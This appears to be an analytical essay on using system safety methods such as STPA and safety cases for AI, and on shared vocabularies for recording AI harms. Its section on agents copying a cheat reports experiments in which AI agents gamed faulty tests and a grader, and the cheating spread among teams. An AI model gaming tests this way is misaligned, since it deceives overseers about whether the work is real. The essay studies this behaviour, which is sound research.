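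In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) get round this by dividing the task instead of the software. They trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in a forest, and split the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The drone learned the whole mission at once, but they tested each phase separately. They also replaced much of the brainstorming in step four with experiments, adding disturbances such as wind and watching what went wrong.

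In the second phase, the hazard was the drone coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. In still air the drone got past a single tree in all 20 trials, and in a light wind of 4.5 metres per second it succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent at 9 metres per second and 40 per cent at 18 metres per second. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and around obstacles like those in its training. To extend these limits, they added stronger winds to the training and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles.

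Their conclusion is too generous by their own definitions. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree without hitting it. This broke the first constraint on their list and was a hazard without a loss, which STPA is meant to catch. Twenty trials are also very few. A drone that failed in 10 per cent of flights would still have about a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

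The penalty for flying too close is weaker than a constraint. To score the tests, they used the formula

$$\text{Penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

where $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum distance and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ the distance that the drone's laser sensor measures. At 0.10 metres from a tree, the drone scores −5 × (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.25 = −3. If training uses a penalty like this, the software can accept it whenever a shorter route earns more than it costs. The constraint "stay at least 0.25 metres away" permits no such exchange.

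Senczyszyn and colleagues have not yet published results for the retrained drone. They acknowledge that their tests could miss rare situations and that a simulation may differ from a real forest. They also can't fully explain why the network made its mistakes, so their scenarios describe the conditions under which it fails but often not the cause.

### Which remedy to try first

A constraint defines what must not happen, and the designers still have to choose a way of preventing it. Leveson, in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, gives an order of preference:

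1. Eliminate the hazard from the design.
2. Find its causes and make it less likely.
3. Control the hazard once it occurs.
4. Reduce the damage.

Elimination comes first because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem and reacting in time. Leveson's methods for it include substitution, such as replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, and simplification, or using fewer parts and modes of operation. The lower ranks are for hazards that designers can't eliminate. The Dutch hospital can't eliminate late diagnosis, because sepsis is hard to recognise and giving every premature baby antibiotics would replace one hazard with another. It can make late diagnosis less likely with a better alarm, control it by having a second doctor review infants who get worse, and reduce the damage by keeping intensive care ready.

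Several ranks can work together. Suppose a state lets a company's software issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The short list eliminates some hazards. Isotretinoin capsules, a treatment for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. Since the software can't prescribe capsules, it can't give them to a pregnant patient, even if it misjudges her case. This is simplification in Leveson's sense, and its drawback is that patients who need stronger drugs still have to see a doctor. It also works only if something outside the model enforces the list, such as a program that rejects prescriptions for any other drug. If the list were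 only an instruction to the model, a prescription for capsules would be unlikely but still possible.

Other hazards remain, such as the software mistaking a different skin disease for acne or recommending a cream to which the patient is allergic. The physician's review can only mitigate these hazards, and it does less at each stage. Suppose also that 4 in every 100 prescriptions are unsuitable and that a physician who reviews one recognises the problem three times out of four. Among the first 100 patients, the physician stops three unsuitable prescriptions and misses one. Among the next 400, all 16 unsuitable prescriptions go out, and the physician finds 12 of them when the patients may already be using the cream. If the weekly sample then covers one patient in ten, 40 of the next 1,000 patients get an unsuitable prescription and the physician finds about three. The review can still show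 that the software has a problem, but it now protects very few patients.

Loosening the review makes sense if the early patients show that serious errors are rare enough. Five hundred patients are enough to detect common errors, but not to reliably detect uncommon ones. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 39 per cent chance of occurring among the first 500 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39), and the physician might not recognise it. The design should therefore exclude the most severe hazards, as the short list does with capsules. If the company replaced the model after the 500th patient, the physicians' findings would apply to software no longer in use, and there would be a good case for approving every prescription in advance again.

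## How well does system safety work for AI?

Most of the evidence on system safety for AI shows that people can use its methods and like them. There is much less evidence on whether the methods prevent harm, because it is hard to measure how often a hazard analysis misses a hazard. A missed hazard may cause no loss for years, and a hazard that the analysts removed leaves no accident to count.

### Case studies by the method's own supporters

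The three case studies behind PHASE, the version of STPA for AI, show that the method is usable. The lead author carried out each analysis, checked the hazards against published research and experts' views, and revised the work after comments from the two co-authors. All three then identified the benefits, such as tracing a harm to whoever could have prevented it. They knew some systems better than others. For the sepsis software, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the development team and relied mainly on a published article. For the insulin software, monthly meetings with two researchers took place over eight months.

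The cases show that STPA's four steps work on three very different kinds of AI, but not that they work better than other methods. Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the sepsis model alone could report acceptable accuracy and overlook the danger of a doctor misreading an alarm. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by having a team audit the model. An experienced nurse might also have identified the danger quickly without STPA. The guideline's first outside users were students on a graduate course and workshop participants, whose feedback helped improve it.

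In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) came closer to a comparison. They applied both STPA and FMEA, the older part-by-part search for failures, to the image-generation software at three stages. The table shows how many problems they listed with each method.

| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe control actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
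| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the lists were illustrative and the analysts covered only some of the steps and control actions. The lists' contents are more informative. With each method, the analysts found that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. With STPA, they also found problems between teams, such as the staff responsible for ethical requirements sending the requirements too late for the product team to build the filters.

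The same person led all six analyses, which used the same interviews, so ideas from one method could easily have carried over to the other. The researchers checked their findings against the literature and counted some unreported problems as discoveries, though such problems may be overlooked dangers or no danger at all. The researchers acknowledge that validation is hard when the predicted failures have not happened.

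None of these studies is a controlled comparison of the hazards that different methods miss, and there may not be one for AI yet. Such a test would need a system whose later failures the organisers know but the analysts don't. One team would use STPA, another FMEA and a third its usual checklist, all with the same documents and number of hours. The organisers would then count how many of the real failures each team had predicted, and how many of its warnings matched no real failure.

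Analysts who study a past disaster already know what went wrong before they start. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, applied STPA to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and found three mechanisms behind it. In one, several divisions of the tax administration entered warnings about people in the same database under different standards, so caseworkers couldn't tell who had entered or changed a warning.

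The administration also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Its risk models sent any new signal about them to caseworkers, and until 2019 the administration used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

The third mechanism, which no test of the risk models would have revealed, was a misunderstanding about a box labelled "1x1" on a form. A tick meant that someone should look at the case again. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took a tick as proof of fraud, so the family lost its right to a personal payment plan.

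It is a good example of a wrong process model, but Enbergs and colleagues took the facts about the box from a 2021 report by the consultancy PwC. STPA therefore helped them to organise what investigators had already found. An analyst might have found it in advance, but only if someone had thought to include the debt collectors. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* has a similar limitation. It identifies five types of hazard that could have arisen from a large Dutch city's fraud detection model, but the city had already stopped using the model.

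### What practitioners think of it

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who deal with the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer explained STPA and FMEA in about five minutes each, using a surgical technique and a car tyre as examples, and then discussed each method with the participant for ten minutes. Participants strongly agreed that such methods would give their work a useful structure. Many liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose.

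Participants were less confident that their employers would adopt either method. One product manager said that both were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". They were interested in trying STPA only if they first saw concrete evidence that it worked. Their reactions show that STPA appeals to people who need a method, but they could hardly judge how well it performs after a five-minute introduction. Rismani and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

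Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024), in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*, interviewed twelve professionals who build, manage or supervise machine learning systems for the Dutch government. Asked open questions about risks, the interviewees mentioned poor data and algorithms, but also complicated organisations, a weak safety culture, a lack of knowledge, and systems too complex for anyone to oversee. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions until all the organisations involved met and discovered that one of them was interpreting data differently from the organisation that sent it. Each organisation could have tested its own software thoroughly without finding this error.

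The interviewees did not bring up four ideas that are central to system safety:

- stating explicitly what must not happen
- designing for causes outside the software
- mapping who controls what
- expecting risks to grow over time

Delfos and colleagues conclude that these ideas deserve more attention and that the interviews support the theory. But their reasoning makes it hard for the theory to fail. The researchers treated any of the theory's ideas that interviewees raised as support for it, and any they didn't raise as something the interviewees had overlooked. Only a statement that contradicted the theory would have counted against it. The researchers had also taken their initial labels for sorting the answers from Leveson's concepts. The interviews are better evidence of what Dutch officials worry about than of whether system safety would help them.

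### Agents that copy a cheat

The best evidence that tests of single components can miss dangerous behaviour comes from experiments that didn't use STPA. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

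When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A developer who tested the agents only one at a time would have had no reason to expect so much cheating in teams.

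The wording of the instructions also made a difference. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Agents kept copying cheats even after an AI reviewer was added to check the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. In STPA's terms, the reviewer took the right control action, but the hazard arose anyway because agents could still learn from the record how to cheat. A designer who had drawn the record as a source of feedback might have thought to keep rejected code out of it.

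Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30 per cent in networks without them.

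These experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But a cheat can also start and spread without being planted, as in a Google DeepMind simulation described by Import AI (2026). A hundred agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems and solved 37 in just under an hour. One agent then found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

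Vaid found the cheating with ordinary experiments, so the results do not prove that STPA would have predicted it. Many of the experiments showed a single agent a prepared record, a test that any developer could add to an evaluation of a single model. The results are a reason to test a component in the surroundings where it will work, and a control diagram is one way to find out what those surroundings contain.

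One model's results also support the opposite approach. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Here, choosing a different component was enough to prevent the hazard. This may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model did. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* acknowledges that the company is still very uncertain about how agents will interact at scale.

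### Objections and replies

STPA starts from a list of losses, and people disagree about which outcomes of AI are unacceptable. Rismani and colleagues reply that writing the list first at least makes omissions visible, so people can challenge them. This helps only if people outside the company can see the list. Even then, the method can't settle whether a product should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. STPA might make it marginally safer, but would not resolve the objections of people who oppose automating the task at all. They could ask to add "loss of dignity" to the list, but STPA has no rule for deciding whether they or the company should prevail.

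A team that has found 47 unsafe control actions but has time to deal with only ten must decide where to start, and STPA gives no probabilities to guide that choice. FMEA ranks failures by rating each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the ratings. For example, a rare but fatal failure might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, which ranks it below a frequent nuisance that scores 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. If the analyst raises the fatal failure's likelihood rating from 2 to 3, its score rises to 90 and it moves ahead of the nuisance.

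For social harms, such scores are often guesses. One scientist whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed could not say whether some risks were 10 or 90 per cent likely. According to Delfos and colleagues, Leveson recommends fixing risks that are hard to quantify before trying to measure them. That is good advice when the remedy is cheap, such as telling debt collectors what a ticked box means, but it is less useful when two expensive remedies compete for the same budget. In that case, a team can rank the losses by severity and use frequencies where it has data.

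Companies are most likely to act on the objection that the analysis takes too much time. The image-generation study needed 12 hours per boundary, so at that rate a system with three boundaries would take 36 hours. If the developers replaced the model six times a year and repeated the analysis each time, it would take 216 hours, or more than five working weeks, not counting the time to gather information or fix problems. A large developer or a government department can spare that time.

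Changing how people work is harder. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that their companies reward product teams for launches, and one manager thought firms would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". In the Dutch interviews, a manager said public bodies are wary of large IT projects after past overspending and don't get beyond a "hobbyist level" with machine learning. STPA, like any other careful method, will do little good in such organisations.

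General-purpose AI raises a different problem, because nobody can list all its uses. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they narrowed the analysis to how one film-maker produces and publishes one video. That made the hazards controllable through the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. But each use then needs its own analysis, often by a customer who can't inspect the training data or change the model. The developer can still analyse its own work, including how it trains, tests and updates the model.

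Finally, whoever pays for the analysis usually decides what it covers. A benefits authority could draw the boundary around its scoring software, leave out debt collection and never learn about the "1x1" box. Dobbe wants analysts to identify hazards in ways that do justice to the people most harmed by AI systems, but nothing in the four steps includes those people in the analysis. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. That would reduce individual blind spots, though the analysts might all still work for the same authority. Claimants would be better protected if they or a regulator had a right to see the control diagram and object to it. Audits and benchmarks have the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer them to STPA.

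### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe sees open-ended use as a reason to doubt general-purpose AI itself. In his 2025 response to the first International AI Safety Report, he calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that safety belongs to the whole system, so engineers can derive software requirements only from what must not happen in a particular setting, such as a hospital ward or an office. A model meant for every purpose has no particular setting, so nobody can derive those requirements, and a claim that the model is safe has no clear meaning.

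Dobbe adds that such models are an extreme case of Leveson's curse of flexibility, since nobody fully understands them, and that developers respond to problems by adding filters instead of reconsidering the design. He concludes that simpler systems would be a more logical choice in many safety-critical settings. He also rejects the report's description of harm from malfunctions as "unintended", because a developer who knows that a model makes things up can foresee that it will do so, even if a user may not.

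"Oxymoron" is too strong a word. No component is safe in all surroundings, so the first part of the argument would apply equally to databases and operating systems, which hospitals use every day. Dobbe himself describes how aviation copes with wrong forecasts from AI weather models, because pilots get real-time measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. A hospital could put similar protections around a general-purpose model.

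Some safety constraints also apply almost everywhere. Hardly any legitimate product needs to give users instructions for making a nerve agent, so a developer can train a model to refuse such requests without knowing whether the user is in a hospital or a bank. Safeguards in the model are especially valuable against such dangers because one developer can protect thousands of products at once.

Organisations are already using AI agents while this dispute continues, and Vaid describes the agents as ubiquitous in modern work. Their popularity shows that many organisations find them useful and tolerate their mistakes, but it is weak evidence of safety. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, evidence is increasing that AI systems cause real-world harm.

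The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. It recommends several layers of protection, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* reports, and highlights threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting. This is compatible with system safety, but an analyst would also have to ask how the layers affect one another. Vaid's reviewer, for example, worked almost perfectly as a layer, but a third of the agents still cheated.

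Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays three reasons the report gives for why the risks remain hard to manage. Models' new abilities are unpredictable, their workings are poorly understood, and economic incentives discourage companies from being open. Filters cannot solve the last problem. Dobbe complained that the 2025 report mentioned system safety but left it out of its executive summary and recommendations. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists "system safety assessment" as a separate research priority.

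Some developers have borrowed a different tool from safety engineering, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

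A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller ones and includes an argument for why the evidence supports each one. Feakins and colleagues criticise an early example for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument matters because a model can fail hacking tests for several reasons. It may be unable to hack, the tests may not resemble real attacks, or the testers may not have found the right prompts.

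One criticism is that AI developers use safety cases mostly to justify releasing a finished model. Aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to decisions made throughout its design, not just to its final tests, and they keep the argument up to date until the engine goes out of service. An AI developer that starts its safety case only once the model is finished risks producing what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that confirms a decision already made.

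Feakins and colleagues nevertheless believe that safety cases can help with the most capable models, and they outline one that covers models helping people make weapons of mass destruction and models deceiving their developers. They share much of Dobbe's view of safety but don't accept that the goal is a contradiction. However, a safety case needs a stated use and environment, and a company that sells one model to thousands of customers can't describe all of theirs. The company can argue that the model is very unlikely to help anyone make a nerve agent, but it can't argue that the model is safe for deciding which premature babies need tests until a hospital has described the ward.

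## What would a shared hazard vocabulary need?

A hospital's description of its ward could help a benefits office find its own hazards only if the two describe their problems in comparable terms. The three main proposals for achieving this are a single list of harms and hazards for everyone, tables that translate between the existing lists, and a common record in which everyone answers the same questions about a case using their own sector's categories.

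### One list, translation tables or a common record

The AI Risk Repository is the most developed attempt at a single list. Michaels and colleagues use its 24 subdomains to connect several databases, so a regulator who selects fraud can see on one page the risks researchers have described, the recorded incidents and the relevant governance documents. Slattery and colleagues cite a joint statement by the United States and the EU that shared terms are essential for their approaches to AI risk to work together.

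But a single list will probably never be complete. Abercrombie and colleagues recount that a UN advisory body called it a "fool's errand" to try to list all AI risks for all time. Slattery and colleagues themselves suggest that a taxonomy for a narrow field, such as medical diagnostics, might serve users in that field better.

Translation tables let people keep the lists they already use. Rao and colleagues needed translation to compare developers' risks with recorded incidents. They had a language model classify each incident three times and kept the categories it assigned at least twice. Repetition reduces random variation in the model's answers, but a model that misapplies a category will probably do so every time.

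Airlines had trouble translating between vocabularies long before AI developers did. The Global Aviation Information Network's *Safety Event Descriptor Codes International Standards Development* (2004) reports that converting one airline's event codes into another's loses information, partly because airlines set different thresholds for severity. Translating between AI harm vocabularies would also lose information. For example, the OECD counts lost income as harm to property but the EU perhaps does not, so a table that matched their property categories by name could fail to carry over lost income.

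Translation also takes a lot of work. Linking each of the Repository's 74 frameworks directly to every other would take 2,701 tables (74 × 73 ÷ 2). Translating each one into a central list would take only 74, but someone would first have to write that list.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024) make the best argument for local categories in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry used "vernacularization" to describe how communities adopt human rights principles and restate them in local terms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want communities to do the same with lists of AI harm, because a setting's norms affect what counts as harm there and how bad it is.

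Kennedy and Vargas Campos use education as their example. General lists define misinformation as false or misleading content that gives people false beliefs. In a school, such content can also damage pupils' trust in their teachers and their ability to learn from one another. They therefore rename the category "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and list these consequences under it. This helps identify victims the general category overlooks, such as a teacher who is likely to be blamed when software teaches a class something false and the pupils fall behind. Kennedy and Vargas Campos derived this illustration from educational theory, so teachers and pupils might have written something different.

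A record can hold both a general label and a local one. If 500 schools each used only their own categories, an education ministry could hardly add up their records. Kennedy and Vargas Campos don't want to abolish general lists, which they consider useful for law and policy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 1,331 reported incidents involving children, also combines general and specific categories. It keeps the broad categories of existing lists and adds more specific types, such as sexualisation and compulsive use, for cases that didn't fit the types written for adults.

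A common record is the most promising of the three proposals because it keeps local detail while allowing totals. It still needs a short shared list of general labels, and older records would have to be translated.

### Two cases with the same hazard

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a record that combines fields from existing databases with new ones for causes, severity and types of harm. To be useful for prevention, a record should also state the hazard, the controller who could have prevented it and the missing safety constraint.

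Two invented cases show how this would work. The first is the mother from the earlier example, whose benefit stopped because of an outdated income record. In the second, a man is recovering from a broken hip in a rehabilitation centre. His health insurer's software estimates he needs 16 days there, and the insurer stops paying on day 17, although his doctor wants him to stay another three weeks. He appeals, but he can't afford to stay while he waits, so he goes home and falls. Twelve days after he left, a reviewer decides the insurer should have kept paying.

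| Field | Stopped benefit | Denied treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Three months' income, and rent arrears | Rehabilitation, and an injury from the fall |
| People affected | The mother and her child | The patient, and a daughter who takes unpaid leave to care for him |
| Hazardous state | The suspension takes effect before she can contest it | The refusal takes effect before he can contest it |
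| Controller | The benefits office, which made the suspension rule | The insurer, which ends payment on the day the software estimates |
| Missing constraint | Keep paying until she has had a chance to respond | Keep paying until a reviewer has decided |
| Severity and reversibility | Serious; the office can repay the money but not undo an eviction | Severe; he may never walk as well again |
| Evidence | Known: payment dates and the returned letter. Potential: eviction | Known: discharge date and appeal decision. Potential: that a longer stay would have prevented the fall |
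| Local category | Suspension pending proof of income | Early end of care after hospital |

In both cases, a decision takes effect before the person can contest it. That state leads to a loss only when the decision is wrong and the person doesn't have enough savings to wait, so it fits Leveson's definition of a hazard. Yet the cases look unrelated in most databases. A classification by type of harm would put the first under financial loss and the second under bodily injury. The technical causes also differ, since one office had old data and the insurer's software underestimated a recovery.

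An organisation can also detect this state before it knows who has been harmed. The benefits office can't tell at the time which suspended families are eligible, but it can check whether payments stop before families have received the letter and had time to reply. Retraining the benefits model would not help the insurer's patients, but one constraint could protect both groups: "A decision to end a payment or treatment must not take effect until the person knows the reasons and has had a real chance to contest them." The office might wait 30 days for a reply, while the insurer might have a doctor review each appeal within three days.

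Such a constraint costs money. Suppose the office suspends 100 claims a month, each worth €900, and later finds that 60 of the families were not eligible. Paying everyone for another month would cost up to €54,000 that the office may not get back, and would spare 40 eligible families a month without income. With a shared vocabulary, the office can look up what happened when an insurer or another authority made the same choice, though it must still judge whether this is a good use of public money.

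The constraint doesn't work everywhere. If an insurer refuses to start a treatment, there is no treatment to continue during the appeal, and the patient needs a fast decision. In emergencies, waiting can be dangerous. Jiao and colleagues describe a school near Baltimore where software mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed him. He had no chance to object beforehand, but the police shouldn't wait for an appeal when a student might be armed. A suitable constraint would require a person to check the image before the police act, a step that was missing in this case. The shared hazard also doesn't cover someone who contests a decision in time and wrongly loses, so each sector still has to list its own hazards.

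Real cases are harder to record than invented ones. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the algorithm came into use and when the harm ended. Editors also have to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. Recording the dates of the hazardous state would help. That state begins when an authority adopts a rule that lets it stop payments before investigating, and ends when the authority abolishes the rule. One record could describe the rule, with linked entries for the families.

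Paeth and colleagues took inspiration from a cybersecurity programme that gives each known software vulnerability a single reference number. Such numbers would help keep three reports of one wrongful arrest from being counted as three cases. In one of the database's taxonomies, coders also mark facts as known or potential and record the relevant passages from reports along with their reasons. A later editor can then correct an entry when a court or auditor discovers more.

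### Do people use the words in the same way?

A vocabulary is shared only if different people describe the same case alike. The simplest test is to give two people the same records and count how often they agree, but they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two coders read 100 records and judge whether each decision took effect before the person could contest it. Each coder answers "yes" half the time, and they agree on 70 records. If they had guessed, they would have agreed on about 50 (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the coders achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

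Correcting for chance agreement is especially important for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators classified 300 records of responses to AI incidents. For 97 per cent of records, they agreed on whether "conflict of interest protections" applied, mainly because both rarely used the category. One assigned it to three records and the other to eight, with only one in common, and kappa was 0.17. Agreement was also about 97 per cent for "incident investigation", a much more common category, but kappa was 0.88.

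Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether people outside their team can apply the Repository's taxonomies consistently. This is a serious gap in a list intended as a common reference, though Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy had the same gap when it was published.

Published figures from other projects suggest moderate agreement. Two members of Jiao's team independently classified 150 of the incidents involving children. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the main failure behind it. Their kappa was 0.58 for whether serious harm was plausible when reports did not confirm it. By Krippendorff's usual standard, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.8, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative ones. The coders disagreed most over contested distinctions, such as whether a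 use was improper or malicious.

Even physical harm can be hard to classify. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries from autonomous vehicles, and their agreement with each other averaged a kappa of only 0.56. A language model agreed with the people somewhat more than they agreed with each other, averaging 0.69, but each average comes from at most six pairs of raters.

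In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the researchers who had developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents used it to tag five cases. Their tags overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, not corrected for chance. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background.

Clearer definitions can help annotators agree. In *HarmPot* (2024), three annotators rated how much harm social media posts might cause offline. Agreement was 0.25 in the first round and rose to 0.53 after the researchers clarified the instructions and revised the categories. One revision merged race, ethnicity and nationality into "descent". This makes coding easier but loses information. A record of the Dutch scandal that mentioned only "descent" would omit the use of second nationality as a sign of fraud. Paeth and colleagues conclude that definitions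 and examples can reduce disagreement but not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

A better test could follow *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, for which Ergai, Cohen and colleagues recruited 125 safety professionals from training workshops. Each classified 95 causes of real accidents, five for each of the system's 19 categories, so no category was too rare to test. For a hazard vocabulary, the coders could be benefits officials, nurses, police officers and claimants' advisers who had no part in writing it. They would fill in each field separately and redo some records weeks later to check whether their answers stayed the same.

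High agreement would not be enough to show that a vocabulary is useful, because people who labelled every case "AI failure" would agree perfectly without learning anything. A second test could be to give the completed records to people who had not seen the original reports and ask them to propose a constraint for each case. If they suggested retraining the software in both the mother's case and the hip patient's, the records would have failed to convey the hazard.

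### What aviation's common categories achieved

Aviation has built a common vocabulary of this kind. In 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up a joint group to develop it, according to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*. Five years later, the Global Aviation Information Network still described the industry's terms as "a mixed assortment of languages".

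The group's list for accidents and incidents had reached version 4.1 by June 2004, and CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) is version 4.7. Each of its 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown", has a code, a definition and notes on which events belong there. Coders had to file bird strikes under "other" until the list gained a bird category in 2008. The notes also record such changes, so analysts can update old data.

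Two features of the aviation scheme would suit AI records. An event can have several codes, so an engine failure followed by a loss of control counts as both. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one main failure per incident and had to leave other causes out of their counts. The aviation group also offered its list as a "target" for organisations planning new databases, and didn't ask anyone to replace a working one immediately.

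Many organisations have adopted it. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, used the categories in its *Annual Safety Review 2014*, and the Polish Civil Aviation Authority's *Manual for the classification of aviation occurrences* explains how to apply them so that reports match the national and European databases. According to ICAO, a standing group of officials from about 17 countries, together with manufacturers and international organisations, reviews how the previous year's accidents were classified.

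Local lists have survived alongside the common one. ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* describes the scheme used by Australia's transport investigators, who include only common or important types of event because they find that simple coding gives better data. In the Asia-Pacific region, ICAO officials had to map regional data to the common categories before they could study the risk of mid-air collisions. Aviation therefore uses all three approaches at once. This doesn't show that the common categories made flying safer, since better aircraft and training have also reduced accidents.

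The word "hazard" was harder to agree on than the types of accident. The CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team's *Hazard* (2014), published fifteen years after the team began, gave two definitions because the responsible bodies had not settled on one. In the first, a hazard could be a condition or an object, and in the second only a condition. ICAO later adopted a definition, according to *Hazard Taxonomy Examples*. By then, the team had already divided hazards into environmental, technical, organisational and human ones. AI regulators could likewise start using a common record before they agree on how to define every term in it.

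They should still expect more difficulty than aviation had. Trained investigators examine air accidents under international rules, whereas most entries in AI incident databases come from news reports. Aviation also has one UN agency and specialised national regulators, while a vocabulary for AI would have to suit welfare offices, hospitals, police forces and schools, which answer to different authorities. Most importantly, everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about whether a three-month delay in a benefit payment is one, and a coding manual can't resolve that disagreement.

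### Who sets the terms?

The aviation group's experts came from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigators. Its published list of members includes no passengers' organisation. That probably mattered little, because airlines and passengers both want to avoid crashes. A benefits office and its claimants share fewer interests. The office might record the mother's loss as "late payment, since corrected" and rate it fully reversible, while she would add the rent arrears and the months of fear that she would lose her home.

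The Global Aviation Information Network argued that the organisations expected to adopt a standard should help write it, since they are unlikely to accept one written without them. This is a good reason to include benefits offices and software companies, but if no one else takes part, they will also decide what counts as a loss.

Abercrombie and colleagues opened their group to anyone who answered a public call, and surveyed about 50 users of their incident collection. The work was more open than most, but it took hundreds of hours of unpaid labour. People fighting an eviction rarely have time for that. Paying participants would help, as would holding short sessions in the places where people already seek advice.

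Kennedy and Vargas Campos would have the affected communities lead. They recognise that this takes time and money, and that some groups, such as undocumented immigrants, may refuse because earlier research harmed them. They want AI developers to employ researchers trained in this kind of work. Employing the researchers could give a developer influence over what counts as harm from its own product, so it would be safer for a regulator to choose them and the developer to pay them.

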